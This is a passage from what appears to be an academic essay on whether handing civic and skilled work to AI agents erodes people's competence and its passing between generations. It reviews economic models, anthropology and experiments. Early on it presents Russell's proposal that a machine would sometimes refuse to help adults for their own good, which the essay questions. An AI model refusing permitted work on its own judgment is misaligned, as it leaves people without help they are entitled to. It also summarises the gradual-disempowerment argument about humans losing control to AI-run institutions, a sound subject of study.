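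Russell proposes building machines that serve people's long-term preferences. He thinks people do not want to become feeble, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help, as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. This is the opposite of the parental government that Tocqueville feared. But a machine would still decide when adults need practice, and a committee whose agent refused to draft the budget could buy a different agent. The idea works better if the tenants themselves decide which jobs the agent should leave to them.

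### Institutions that stop needing people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without losing any skill. They say economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions run on human work. A government needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices, and a company needs employees. As AI takes over more of that work, institutions lose less by ignoring people, even if no machine rebels. The effects can also add up across society, for example when companies that need few workers use their wealth to influence the government.

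A small version of this could happen in the tenants' building. The old committee had to knock on doors because only the tenants knew where the damp was. An agent with moisture sensors in the walls can find it without asking them. The five tenants who kept quiet may well get their walls repaired sooner. But nobody has a reason to visit them any more, so if they have a worry that no sensor detects, they are less likely to mention it.

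Governments that live on oil money are a natural comparison because they need little tax from their citizens. Many are undemocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so usefulness is not the only thing that keeps governments attentive. Pensioners are also a difficult case for the argument. They do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies court them because they vote. A defender can answer that pensioners have the support of working people, who expect to grow old themselves. The case against *Gradual Disempowerment* would be much stronger if historians found groups that had no such allies and were no longer needed by the state, but kept its attention for generations through votes and courts alone.

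If Kulveit and colleagues are right, step 5 becomes more important. People who can no longer threaten to strike have to rely on arguing, organising and voting, all of which take civic competence. Their argument also adds support for step 3, since an institution that doesn't need people's help has little reason to give newcomers a job to learn from.

### A machine that makes no mistakes

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, imagines an AI system that, once given a goal, some limits and a role, chooses effective means, gets its facts right and treats people without bias. It can also explain how its answer follows from the goal. Yao stipulates that the system has no rightful authority to decide which goals should count, whose interests matter or who must answer for the result. Yao uses this system to test the case for learning, not to predict what AI will become, because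 if learning matters only while AI makes mistakes, it matters less each time AI improves.

The paper then separates three things that AI might make obsolete. A task is obsolete when most people no longer need to do it, as with grinding grain. A skill is obsolete when it is no longer worth teaching. This seldom happens completely; a doctor who lets software do the arithmetic, for example, still has to notice an absurd result. A formative practice is an activity through which people develop some ability, and it is obsolete only if the ability no longer matters or people can get it elsewhere. Yao thinks people too readily assume that when a task is obsolete, the practice is too. Collecting quotations may be an obsolete task for the tenants' committee, but whether it is an obsolete practice depends on what the members were learning from it.

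Yao names five capacities that people would need even beside a flawless machine:

- End-setting is the ability to state goals and revise them, such as whether the repairs budget should aim for the lowest cost or the fewest days without a lift.
- Reason-giving means connecting a result to considerations that other people can examine and challenge.
- Contestability requires both the ability and the standing to dispute a decision and get a remedy.
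- Refusal and revision belong together, because saying no to a machine is worth little without some other way to do the job.
- Participation means taking part in shared activities, where people learn and practise the other four.

The five are a proposed minimum, and Yao does not present them as a tested scale. They overlap a good deal with civic competence.

Yao uses the term "capacity dissolution" for cases where the product remains but the people who rely on it can no longer explain, dispute or repair it. Unlike deskilling, this can happen while specialists keep their skills, the system performs well and a formal appeal procedure exists. Everyone in the chain assumes that somebody else still understands the work. The tenants might assume that the committee has checked the budget, while the committee assumes that the agent's supplier has checked it and the supplier assumes that checking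 is the committee's job.

At first this looks like progress, because the budgets are tidier and arrive sooner. But a budget no longer shows that the treasurer understands the building, since the association's agent prepares it. The losses also build up, because each task successfully delegated can take away another chance to learn how to supervise delegated work.

Yao's main example is the student essay, which no longer proves that its author understood anything. Yao proposes assessing whether students can defend and revise their work, including against an objection they have not seen before. Tenants at a meeting could do the same by asking a committee member why the roof comes second and then disputing her answer.

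Yao accepts the objection that people have always depended on experts and representatives whose work they could not do themselves. Citizens delegate lawmaking to representatives and remain in charge as long as they can criticise, replace and organise around them. To challenge a housing decision, a tenant needs somebody who can connect her complaint to the reasons for the decision, and a process that might change it. She does not need to understand the allocation algorithm herself. This concession makes step 5 easier to satisfy, since competence can be spread across a society and few people need all of it.

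But depending on one machine is different from depending on many experts. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that people who consult a doctor or lawyer usually delegate only part of the decision and can dispute the advice, whereas a language model may give a single answer instead of a range of considered options. They also discuss "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm and may end up worse off as a group even though it improves each decision taken alone. Suppose sixty housing associations share six surveyors equally. If one surveyor overlooks a certain kind of rot, ten associations are affected, whereas an AI model that overlooks it would affect all sixty if they all used it, and nobody nearby would be likely to notice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that associations could avoid this, for example by using different models or distrusting the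 advice enough to check it.

A more radical objection comes from the idea of the extended mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a tool can be part of a person's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook instead of recalling them. If the notebook is part of Otto's memory, then perhaps the agent is part of the committee's competence. Switching the agent off to test the members would then be as unfair as testing Otto without his notebook.

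This seems right about a spreadsheet that the treasurer built and knows well. It is less convincing about an agent that belongs to someone else, who could change it overnight or triple the price of using it. Nobody can do that to Otto's notes, which he wrote himself. Yao responds that even if thinking is spread across people and tools, someone must still be accountable for what they do together.

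Yao's argument, which is conceptual and does not claim to measure any loss of learning, has a gap. It establishes fairly well that people need the five capacities when they delegate, but not that they must have practised the delegated work to acquire them. Many journalists ask good questions about public budgets that they could never have drawn up. If people who had only ever reviewed AI work could set goals and get bad decisions changed as well as people who used to do the work themselves, the five capacities would still matter, but there would be much less reason to fear losing them.

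### If machines also choose ends well

Yao stipulates that humans choose the goals. Suppose instead that the tenants' agent begins to propose goals itself. It recommends repairing the lift before the roof because two elderly tenants depend on the lift. After ten years, most tenants agree that its priorities have been wiser than their own.

Being good at choosing goals does not give someone the right to choose them. A visitor to the annual meeting could not impose a plan, however excellent it was. So Yao's point about authority still holds. But people could exercise that authority by saying yes once a year, which takes hardly any skill and would put them close to the position of Mill's subjects under a faultless ruler. In both cases, whether people have lost anything depends on whether self-government is more than a means to good decisions.

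Some philosophers deny that a machine could ever reach this point. Wood and Rebera hold that people respond to situations in ways that nobody can reduce to rules, and that if anyone could, developers would probably have coded those abilities into the machines. I don't think this inference works, because a machine may be able to learn an ability that nobody can write down. Language models learn from examples, and they can translate idioms that no programmer wrote a rule for.

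A better reply is that people need some way to tell whether the machine chooses well. Bainbridge's monitoring problem is worse here, because people can check whether a roof leaks, but no instrument shows whether the association was right to put the lift first. Tenants who no longer argue about priorities have little to judge by except the agent's own explanation. Its track record would help only if they could tell whether its past choices were good.

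Russell's design has a related problem. His machines would learn what people want mainly by observing their behaviour, but people often find out what they want by arguing with others, as the committee did over the lift. If they stop, the machines will learn the preferences of people who have thought little about these matters. The introduction to Russell's interview raises the question of how children who never have to do anything would become informed enough to know what they want AI to do.

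So only part of Yao's argument holds. If machines became very good at choosing ends, people would need less skill at choosing them, but they would still need enough to contest and refuse the machines' choices. Without that skill, they could not be confident that the machines chose well. This weaker version of the argument would fail only if someone found a reliable way to check a machine's choice of ends without relying on people who have practice in choosing them.

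Monash Lens' *Social de-skilling* describes a proposal by César Hidalgo, then at MIT, for personal software agents that would learn a citizen's preferences and vote for her in national politics. Hidalgo argues that people have too little time and attention for politics and that some vote for candidates who do not share their views, so an agent might do better. He rightly compares the machine with how citizens decide now rather than with an ideal citizen who reads every manifesto.

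*Social de-skilling* replies that voting rests on discussion, in which people develop civic skills and learn to recognise other people's claims. Losing that discussion would matter less if most voters do little of it. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes politics that adds up people's preferences from politics that forms citizens, and strongly favours the latter. But it concedes that few people today would say their political system sharpens their ability to govern themselves. Even in ancient Athens, its main example, full citizens made up only about ten to twelve per cent of the population.

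If the Cosmos Institute is right about the present, a voting agent would take little practice away from most voters. Step 3 is therefore a weak claim about general elections but a stronger one about juries and committees, where members have to persuade each other to reach a decision. But many voters also sit on committees, and an agent that could vote on their behalf could probably draft the committee's budget too.

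### Which jobs a group can hand over

The organisation DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and make recommendations on public questions. More than a thousand assemblies and similar bodies have met. Its July 2026 paper, *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, argues that assemblies build seven capacities, which it calls muscles because they weaken without use. The paper applies Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive tools to each one. The examples below come from its executive summary, *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026), by Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues.

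| Capacity | AI use likely to weaken it | AI use likely to strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection: examining one's own values | A chatbot infers a participant's position from demographic data | Prompts ask participants to state their values and look for tensions |
| Reasoning: weighing evidence and expertise | AI weighs competing views for the participants | AI turns dense briefing papers into podcasts or videos |
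| Dialogue: listening and giving reasons | AI drafts a participant's contribution | Live translation lets participants follow one another |
| Vulnerability: sharing feelings and tolerating conflict | AI personas replace people with direct experience | AI points out strong objections that the group has passed over |
| Collaboration: reaching a shared judgement | AI presents a finished summary of what the group said | AI drafts a first summary for the group to revise |
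| Imagination: picturing alternatives in detail | AI supplies the possible futures | AI finds earlier projects and precedents |
| Facilitation: guiding a discussion fairly | AI decides who speaks and for how long | Private hints help a novice run the discussion |

Most of these entries are informed guesses. DemocracyNext admits that many of these tools have not undergone Krakauer's test, which is to take the tool away. It relies partly on the impressions of facilitators, some of whom say that participants lose energy when AI sorts their ideas for them. The facilitators know assemblies well, but they have a professional interest in the answer.

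The paper's classification of automation is more useful for the tenants. Handing over some jobs barely weakens the participants' abilities. DemocracyNext puts transcription, translation and scheduling in this class, and the tenants could add booking the plumber. Taking minutes is a less clear case, because a new member who does it has to follow the argument and decide what mattered. But Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without taking anything in, so the loss from automating minutes may be small.

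Handing over other jobs does reduce what people learn but may still be worthwhile, as when AI writes a first summary that participants then question. Comparing quotations is probably another such job. The members no longer make the telephone calls that taught them whose estimates always rise, although they could recover some of that knowledge if the agent showed past estimates beside the final bills. In return they get more quotations, and the nurse on night shifts has time to serve.

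The remaining class in DemocracyNext's paper is automation that destroys the benefit it is supposed to deliver, such as making sense of a discussion for the people who had it. The paper's extreme case is a simulated population that a researcher can question instead of assembling real people. The simulation may predict opinions with little effort, but citizens don't learn anything from it.

This label fits an assembly better than a housing committee. An assembly exists to find out what people conclude after talking to each other, so a machine that does the talking for them defeats the purpose. A housing committee's job is largely to keep the building in good repair, which a machine might do very well. Letting the agent decide between the lift and the roof defeats the purpose only to the extent that the tenants also want to settle among themselves what they owe one another. Sending the agent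 to defend the budget at the annual meeting defeats the purpose more clearly, because that meeting is held so that the people in charge can answer for what they have done.

DemocracyNext leaves open the hard case in which a tool produces a measurably better recommendation, and the participants understand why it is better but could not have produced it themselves. The tenants would face this case with a very good agent. It might help to follow Yao's suggestion of keeping "formative friction", meaning effort that teaches something, and removing effort that only shuts people out. The committee could write down its own priorities before it sees the agent's ranking, then explain any differences to the other tenants. This would take perhaps an evening instead of thirty hours. The committee would still get some practice in setting goals and giving reasons, but none in walking round the building,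 and nobody knows how much of the learning came from the walk.

Here, too, some hope that people will move on to higher skills. DemocracyNext grants that a calculator competes with mental arithmetic but also lets people move on to more advanced mathematics. AI that sorts opinions might likewise free an assembly to spend longer on its deepest disagreements. Researchers could have some groups sort their own ideas and others leave the sorting to AI, then give both a new dispute to settle unaided. If the AI-assisted groups did as well or better, that use of AI would no longer look self-defeating.

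DemocracyNext applies the same standard to people. A facilitator who does all the work can leave a group no better at running its own discussions, and the same goes for a property manager who never explains anything. In its view, the best facilitators gradually withdraw as the group learns to manage without them. Tenants could ask the same of an AI agent, for example by having it do less of the budget each year.

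AI may also give practice in self-government to people who were previously shut out and would otherwise get none. In Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, a citizens' assembly of forty people deliberated in seven languages, and an AI tool helped give each member a daily summary in their own language, reviewed by facilitators. The Cosmos Institute doubts that any AI system can form citizens, because it thinks people learn citizenship by being responsible for consequences together. But it agrees that AI can make it easier to start, for instance by rewriting a council's planning document in words that residents understand.

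Yao warns that the gains may go to people who already have power. Some people learn to direct and question the system, while others only receive finished results. In the tenants' building, translated papers might allow a family with little English to join the committee for the first time. If the committee still argues about the lift, the family gains practice in making decisions with others. If the committee approves the agent's budget in ten minutes, the family gets a vote but learns very little, and whoever writes the agent's instructions makes most of the decisions.

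## Formal models of how skill passes between generations

A family that joins the tenants' committee but learns very little there will have little to teach the people who join after it. Some economists and anthropologists have calculated how such losses would add up over generations. Their models mostly assume step 2 of the argument, that newcomers learn from people who already have the skill, so they can't show that it is true. They can show how much would be lost if it is true, and under what further conditions, though a housing committee may not meet all of those conditions.

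### Learning from one expert

The most detailed of the recent models comes from an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, imagines an economy in which everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. It has these rules:

1. Novices start out identical and have no money. Experts differ in skill, and everyone can see who is good but not how they do it.
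2. An expert runs one project, made up of a fixed set of routine tasks. Machines do the tasks they are able to do, and do them better than novices would. Novices do the rest.
3. Each novice works for one expert, and each expert who runs a project needs several novices.
4. By the end of the period, a novice has exactly the same skill as the expert she worked beside. She cannot get it any other way, because the knowledge is tacit.
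5. Novices cannot borrow to pay for this training, since no lender can verify tacit knowledge or repossess it. They can pay only by working for less, and wages cannot fall below zero.

Both generations are the same size and each working expert takes several novices, so there are not enough novices for every expert. The most skilled experts get them, because novices will accept lower pay to learn from the best. The least skilled experts have nobody to work with and pass nothing on. Each generation therefore copies the skills of only the better experts in the one before it, so skill rises even though nobody in the basic model invents anything.

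A simplified case shows how fast the skill threshold rises. If each working expert trains n novices, one expert in n is enough to train the whole next generation. If skill follows a Pareto law, in which outstanding people are rare but much more common than under a bell curve, the share of experts with at least q times the minimum skill is q^(−θ), where a higher θ means fewer outstanding people. The top 1/n of experts train everyone, and the least skilled of them has n^(1/θ) times the minimum skill. The least skilled member of the next generation will have that much skill, so the threshold and output both grow by a factor of n^(1/θ) per generation. (Ide uses θ for the inverse of this exponent, so the published formula has n^θ.) With θ = 3 and n = 8, the top eighth of experts train everyone and the threshold doubles each generation. With n = 4, the top quarter do, and the threshold rises by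 a factor of about 1.59.

If machines take over half of the novices' tasks, n falls from eight to four. Experts in the top eighth then each let four novices go, and those novices find work with experts in the next eighth down, who previously had none. The total number of entry-level jobs stays the same, because a quarter of the experts with four novices each employ as many people as an eighth with eight each.

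Output jumps at once. If machines are 10% more productive than novices, the four units of work they take over raise each project's output by a factor of 1.1⁴, or about 1.46. Twice as many experts now run projects, but the newly active ones are less skilled, so total output is multiplied by about another 1.59 rather than 2. Half the novices now learn from people who would not have taught anyone before, and those novices will be worse teachers themselves.

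| Generations since automation | Minimum skill, eight novices per expert | Minimum skill, four novices per expert | Output with automation ÷ output without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.59 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.52 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.35 | 0.92 |

With these numbers, the automated economy stays ahead for three generations and falls behind in the fourth. Anyone who compared the two economies during about the first seventy-five years would conclude that automation had been beneficial, and would find as many novices in work as before. To see the problem, they would have to look at growth rates or track who was learning from whom.

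Experts who let novices go have no reason to consider the later losses. Novices already work for almost nothing, so they can't pay to stay with a top expert. If they could, those who wanted to stay would offer her more than the machine saves her. Ide cites McKinsey's acceptance rate of about 0.6% as a sign that such places are scarce, but admits that firms also reject applicants for lack of ability. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to later generations. Above a certain weight, automation reduces total welfare even though it immediately raises output.

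Nearly all of the long-run growth depends on the fat tail of the Pareto law. If outstanding experts are as rare as they would be under a bell curve, growth fades to nothing however many novices each expert trains. Ide defends the assumption by arguing that people may have limited skill but draw on an unlimited stock of possible ideas. That seems reasonable for surgery or engineering. It is harder to believe that each generation of chairwomen could be twice as good as the last at running a meeting, so the realistic question for civic skill is whether it holds steady.

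In one of the model's extreme cases, each expert needs fewer than one novice on average, so some novices find no expert and learn nothing. With half a novice per expert, the economy's maximum possible output halves every generation. This is the purest form of never-skilling, and it is closer to the tenants' situation than the worked case is, because a committee that approves the agent's budget in ten minutes doesn't need newcomers to do any of the work.

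### When automation helps novices

Each expert in the basic model can manage only one project. Ide also considers the case where machines save experts enough time to manage more. Suppose an expert who used to train eight novices on one project can now run three projects with four novices each. She trains twelve, and the threshold grows by a factor of about 2.29 per generation instead of doubling. With two projects she would train eight, as before, so the threshold grows faster only if the time saved more than makes up for the smaller teams.

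This scale effect cannot outweigh displacement if the time an expert spends on supervision adds up task by task, because her hours are limited and any she spends checking machines leave fewer for novices. It can if machines are much better than novices and the slowest part of each project does not tie up her time. Ide thinks the early data on junior hiring fit displacement better than a scale effect, but concedes that they do not show whom the displaced juniors went on to work with.

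The type of work that machines take over also matters. In an extension of the model, some novice tasks bring no contact with the expert's judgement and so teach nothing. If three of the eight novices do such tasks, the growth of skill depends only on the other five, and machines can replace the three without slowing it. This supports DemocracyNext's view that an assembly loses little by automating its scheduling. Technology that creates new work for novices raises the growth of skill, provided the work is valuable enough for experts to adopt it. The tenants would be in that position if they spent their spare hours on a campaign against the landlord that needed more newcomers than the budget did.

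Ide also cites some empirical evidence for step 2. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais studied engineers at a large American firm whose offices closed and later reopened. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code. Oyer found that economists who finished their doctorates in years with few academic jobs started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. Both findings suggest that a beginner's colleagues matter. But neither study involved AI, and lower-ranked departments differ from higher-ranked ones in more than their senior staff, for example in how much time they leave for research.

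### Why an expert takes on a novice

Experts in Ide's model always want some novices. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) asks whether an expert would continue to take any. Firms have long had a reason to avoid training people in general skills, because a rival can hire them away afterwards. Garicano's Silicon Continent post *The AI Becker problem* describes the usual solution, which is that juniors earn money for the firm while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. AI can now do more and more of that work, and Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that apprentices are losing what they offer in exchange for knowledge.

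But AI may also make a fully trained person more productive, which gives the firm more to teach and more to gain from a trainee in her later years. The main result sets these two effects against each other. Take what a graduate of the training produces with AI and divide it by what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, apprenticeships are guaranteed to be at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below e, training gets shorter and further advances in AI could end it. (In a later version, Garicano and Rayo divide instead by the output of a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI.)

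A simplified version of the bargain shows why the number is e. A trainee works unpaid for T years, and the firm keeps what she produces. She can leave at any time and earn what she is then worth, so the firm must release its knowledge slowly enough that she never gains by leaving early. That limits her output at any moment to a graduate's output X, discounted at rate r for the years she still has to serve. Her output therefore starts at X·e^(−rT), and the firm's total discounted profit is T·X·e^(−rT), which is largest when T = 1/r. At a discount rate of 10% a year, training lasts ten years and the trainee starts out producing X/e, or about 37% of a graduate's output.

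An AI system that can do less than 37% of a graduate's work does not change this arrangement. If it can do 60%, a trainee who can do less is of no use to the firm, so training has to start at that level. It then lasts about five years and earns the firm about 17% less profit. If the system can do 90%, training lasts about a year and earns roughly a quarter of the original profit, which might not cover overheads such as office space.

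In Ide's worked case, every novice still finds a teacher, but some find worse ones. In Garicano and Rayo's model, firms may stop teaching altogether, and this could happen quite suddenly in a trade where AI improves faster than the people who use it. Rayo suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay after they qualify, or that governments could subsidise training. He prefers to have universities bring students up to a level where they are already more useful than AI alone. Classrooms would then have to teach what people used to learn at work, and Bainbridge doubted that they could do so for plant operators.

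### How many people there are to copy

In both of these models, a novice learns from a single expert. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich asked what happens when a learner can choose among many people but copies imperfectly. He began with the case of Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) argued that Tasmanian societies lost a series of valuable skills and technologies over the 8,000 or so years before European explorers began arriving in the eighteenth century. These probably included bone tools, fitted winter clothing, fishing spears and boomerangs.

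Suppose that each learner tries to copy the most skilled of N people. Copying is hard, so a typical learner ends up worse than the person she copied, by an amount α. But results vary, and β measures by how much. A few learners, through luck or talent, do better than their model, and they become the ones whom the next generation copies. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be. With the bell-like but lopsided curve that Henrich chose to describe copying, average skill changes in each generation by

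−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the skill lost in copying, and the second is the skill the group gains from having N attempts to choose from. This gain grows slowly as N increases because it depends on the logarithm of N.

If a skill's α is seven times β, gains and losses balance when ln N = 7 − 0.577, or when N is about 616. Among 1,000 practitioners the skill grows by 0.49β per generation, and among 300 it decays by 0.72β. For an easier skill, with α only three times β, the break-even group is about eleven people. A shrinking population should therefore keep its simple skills and lose its difficult ones, which is roughly the pattern Henrich saw in Tasmania.

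In a hypothetical city, 1,000 volunteer treasurers draw up budgets and learn from the best of one another's work. If 700 of them hand the job to AI agents, the other 300 have fewer people to copy, and their skill begins to decay. A housing association that still does its own budget could therefore lose the skill because its neighbours stopped doing theirs. This does not follow from any of the arguments from Aristotle to Yao. The effect occurs only if treasurers learn from people outside their own building. A committee of six people who learn only from one another loses no skill when others delegate, but it can sustain only fairly easy skills, those with α less than about 2.4 times β.

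The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide a faster and better-documented case. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older and more experienced members. The survivors no longer made kayaks, bows and arrows or the fish spears called leisters, and for about forty years they did without them, although all three would have helped them get food. In the 1860s a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to make these things again. The tools had been part of daily life within living memory, yet it seems that having seen them was not enough to recreate them. That supports step 2. It also shows that a group can recover a lost skill quickly if somebody else has kept it. (Colder years with less open water may also have made kayaks less useful, so the deaths might not explain the whole loss.)

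Archaeologists who dispute the population effect make two main objections. The first is that it appears in the models only under implausible conditions. The formula above holds only if every learner finds and copies the best practitioner. If learners copy someone at random instead, average skill changes by −α + 0.577β however many practitioners there are. In many small societies children learn mostly from their parents, which is closer to copying at random than to seeking out the best practitioner.

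The other objection is that the predictions conflict with the evidence. Among hunter-gatherers, the complexity of a group's tools seems to correlate more closely with climate and the risk of hunger than with population size. In Tasmania, bone tools disappeared several thousand years after the island was cut off, and people may have given up fishing because seals and wallabies fed them better. If so, they abandoned these skills because they had something else to do.

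Defenders reply that other research links larger populations to faster innovation, and they point to laboratory experiments. In one, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014), including Henrich, had ten successive groups learn image editing from the group before. Skill rose when each learner could study the work of five predecessors, but not when each could study only one. This makes the mechanism believable on a small scale, but it does not settle what happened in Tasmania, where the thin evidence fits several explanations. The Polar Inuit case is stronger evidence for step 2, but it is a single case, and it bears more on losing the people who know than on having too few of them.

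### Knowledge that nobody owns

People also learn from what others leave behind, such as textbooks, court judgments and old arguments in a local newspaper. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) modelled how AI might reduce that shared stock. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) explain and criticise the model in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*. The model distinguishes general knowledge, such as the principles of pathology, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. Each is more useful when combined with the other. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis learns about the patient and adds a little to what doctors know in general. She does all the work, but others share the benefit of the added general knowledge, so people make too little effort even without AI.

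AI that answers the particular question removes much of the doctor's reason to make the effort, and adds nothing to the general stock. Kallel and El Louadi put this into a simplified equation:

G′ = (1 − δ)G + λe,

where G is the stock of general knowledge this year and G′ next year's, δ is the share that goes out of date each year, e is average effort and λ is how much each unit of effort adds. The stock settles where additions equal losses, at G = λe/δ. If 5% goes out of date each year and effort adds 0.04, the stock settles at 0.8 on a scale from zero to one. If AI halves people's effort, it settles at 0.4. The full model adds feedback, because AI's advice gets worse as the stock it draws on shrinks, and that can produce a tipping point beyond which knowledge falls to a low level and stays there.

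Something similar could happen in the tenants' building. When the old committee argued at the annual meeting about the lift and the roof, everyone in the room learned something about the building. If each tenant asks the agent about her own flat in private, she may get a better answer than she would have at the meeting, but the other tenants don't hear it.

Collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs, and nobody has measured how sharply they do. Professional norms, curiosity or a legal duty to sign the accounts might keep them working. Kallel and El Louadi also question the assumption that AI cannot add to general knowledge. They note that the mechanism fails outright if people regularly put the effort they save into harder problems and share the results. The most direct evidence they cite is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public website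 where programmers help each other, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT came out. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same discussions to private channels.

### From firms to committees

None of these models was built for civic life, and the differences matter more for some results than for others.

Volunteers earn no wages, so much of the economics doesn't apply directly. An experienced treasurer doesn't train her successor for profit, so the ratio e doesn't help her decide whether to do it. She has other reasons to train a newcomer, who can take over the dull half of the work and eventually replace her so that she can retire. An AI agent weakens both reasons, since it does the dull half and lets her step down without training anyone. The tenants who will need a capable treasurer in twenty years have no vote on this, just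 as Ide's novices have no money to bid with. So even without wages, a committee may give up training too easily.

Ide's claim about the mix of teachers applies less well to self-government. It depends on newcomers seeking out the best experts, but a tenant who joins her building's committee learns from whoever happens to be on it. If she learns from someone chosen more or less at random, having fewer newcomers beside each experienced member need not lower the average quality of teaching. Learning then depends mainly on whether newcomers work beside an experienced person at all. So the number of places for newcomers, which Ide warns economists not to rely on, is a fairly good measure for committees. Unions and political parties may be closer to Ide's model, because ambitious young members try to work for the best organisers.

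Civic learners also usually have several teachers, none of them outstanding. Someone might learn to keep calm in an argument from her mother, to read accounts from a colleague and to run a meeting from a shop steward. If one of the three starts to rely on AI, she can still learn from the other two. Because the models assume a single mentor and exact copying, they probably exaggerate how fragile this kind of learning is. But weak teachers pass on mistakes, and the benefit of larger groups in Henrich's model is lost if nobody can identify the best practitioner. Good treasurers, for example, are hard to recognise from outside, because a building in good repair may just be new.

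A written record should slow the loss. The Polar Inuit had no manual for making kayaks, whereas a tenants' association has minutes, old budgets and probably a handbook from a federation of associations. But Ide limits the model to tacit knowledge because people can copy and distribute the rest. Ide also follows the economic historian Joel Mokyr in arguing that readers need tacit knowledge to interpret written instructions. A new treasurer can read in the minutes that the committee put the lift before the roof in 2024, but she may not be able to tell that it had given up on getting an honest quotation for the roof. Better minutes could record such reasons, and an agent could take very full ones. Researchers could test how much of a committee's skill would survive on paper by giving novices a complete file from a past dispute and comparing them with novices who had sat through it.

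Machines that teach would change the results most. Ide leaves this possibility open, noting that AI could give novices a wide range of examples and guidance whenever they want it. In Henrich's formula, a good tutor would reduce α, the amount lost in copying. If α fell from seven times β to six, the break-even number would drop from about 616 to about 227, and the 300 treasurers who still did their own budgets could maintain the skill. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with a well-designed AI tutor, which made them work through the reasoning themselves, learned more in less time than students in a class built around active exercises. But the researchers tested them only right after the lessons, not later without the tutor, so the trial does not show how much they retained.

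A tutor in civic skills would also need material to teach from, and records of real committees arguing over budgets would be good for this. Plenty exist today, but they will gradually go out of date as building costs, laws and tenants change. If most committees delegate, only those that still do their own work could produce new records.

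## Experiments on civic practice

All of these models assume that people learn a skill by doing the work. For civic skills, that assumption is step 1 of the argument, and the cleanest way to test it is to choose at random who gets to practise. Researchers can rarely assign committee seats at random, but they have randomly varied who speaks at staff meetings and who gets a letter urging them to vote. They have also compared people whose birthdays fell just before and just after the cut-off for voting in an election.

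### Twenty minutes a week

In *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority*, Wu and Paluck (2020) tested a mild version of Pateman's workplace prediction in a Chinese textile factory and among administrative staff at an American university.

The factory had 65 sewing groups with 1,752 workers, nearly all of them women. Each morning a supervisor lectured the group for twenty minutes about its output and wrote every worker's target on a whiteboard. In randomly chosen groups, a research assistant ran this meeting once a week for six weeks. She asked the workers to discuss problems in their work and announce their own targets, while the supervisor kept quiet. In the other groups, an assistant silently watched the usual lecture, so both sets of workers had a visitor. In the American experiment, which covered 32 departments with 172 staff, supervisors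 led the new meetings themselves after some training in how to listen. Each participant had about two hours of these meetings in total.

The researchers surveyed the Chinese workers four weeks after the last meeting and the American staff two weeks after it. They adjusted the differences in this table for age, sex and similar characteristics.

| Outcome | Scale | New meetings | Usual meetings | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
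|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to authority, China | 1–6 | 3.87 | 4.23 | −0.39 (−0.55 to −0.23) |
| Deference to authority, US | 1–7 | 2.70 | 2.90 | −0.44 (−0.85 to −0.03) |
| Belief that the world is just, China | 1–6 | 3.86 | 4.10 | −0.26 (−0.34 to −0.18) |
| Belief that the world is just, US | 1–7 | 3.93 | 4.18 | −0.23 (−0.45 to −0.005) |
| Participation in politics, China | 1–6 | 4.06 | 3.80 | +0.29 (0.13 to 0.45) |
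| Participation in family and social life, China | 1–6 | 4.54 | 4.41 | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |

A score of 4 on the Chinese scale means "slightly agree", so the average worker moved from just above slight agreement with obedience to just below it. Wu and Paluck describe the attitude changes as roughly one standard deviation, but the scores lay so close together that this meant a shift of less than half a point in the averages. The American result is less certain because the unadjusted gap in deference is only 0.20, it more than doubles after the adjustments, and its interval almost reaches zero.

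Participation outside work rose by 0.18, averaged over politics and private life. The interval printed beside that figure is the one for family and social life, apparently by mistake. The researchers measured participation only in China, and one of the political questions asked how often people follow political news, which doesn't involve organising anything.

All of this is self-report, and in China the assistants who had run the meetings also collected the surveys. They had spent six weeks encouraging workers to speak, so those workers may simply have felt freer to give critical answers. There is some evidence against that. The same workers rated their own factory's management more favourably than other workers did, and although they saw more conflict between managers and workers in Chinese society, they did not see more between rich and ordinary people. If they had just felt freer to complain,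 they would probably have been more critical in all three answers. Still, nobody checked whether these women later did anything differently at home or in public.

The new meetings mainly changed who did the talking. Workers gained very little power, since managers still ran the factory, and they got no new information, because the assistants took their prompts from the supervisors' usual lectures. This makes the experiment the best evidence that having a voice matters in itself. But the boss also stayed silent in the meetings and workers made a public promise about targets, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of having a voice.

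The experiment also did not test a skill. Someone who defers less to authority may be more willing to ask why the roof comes second in the repairs budget, but she will not necessarily be better at judging the answer. The experiment therefore provides evidence about something close to civic responsibility, but hardly any about civic competence.

### Does voting once make people vote again?

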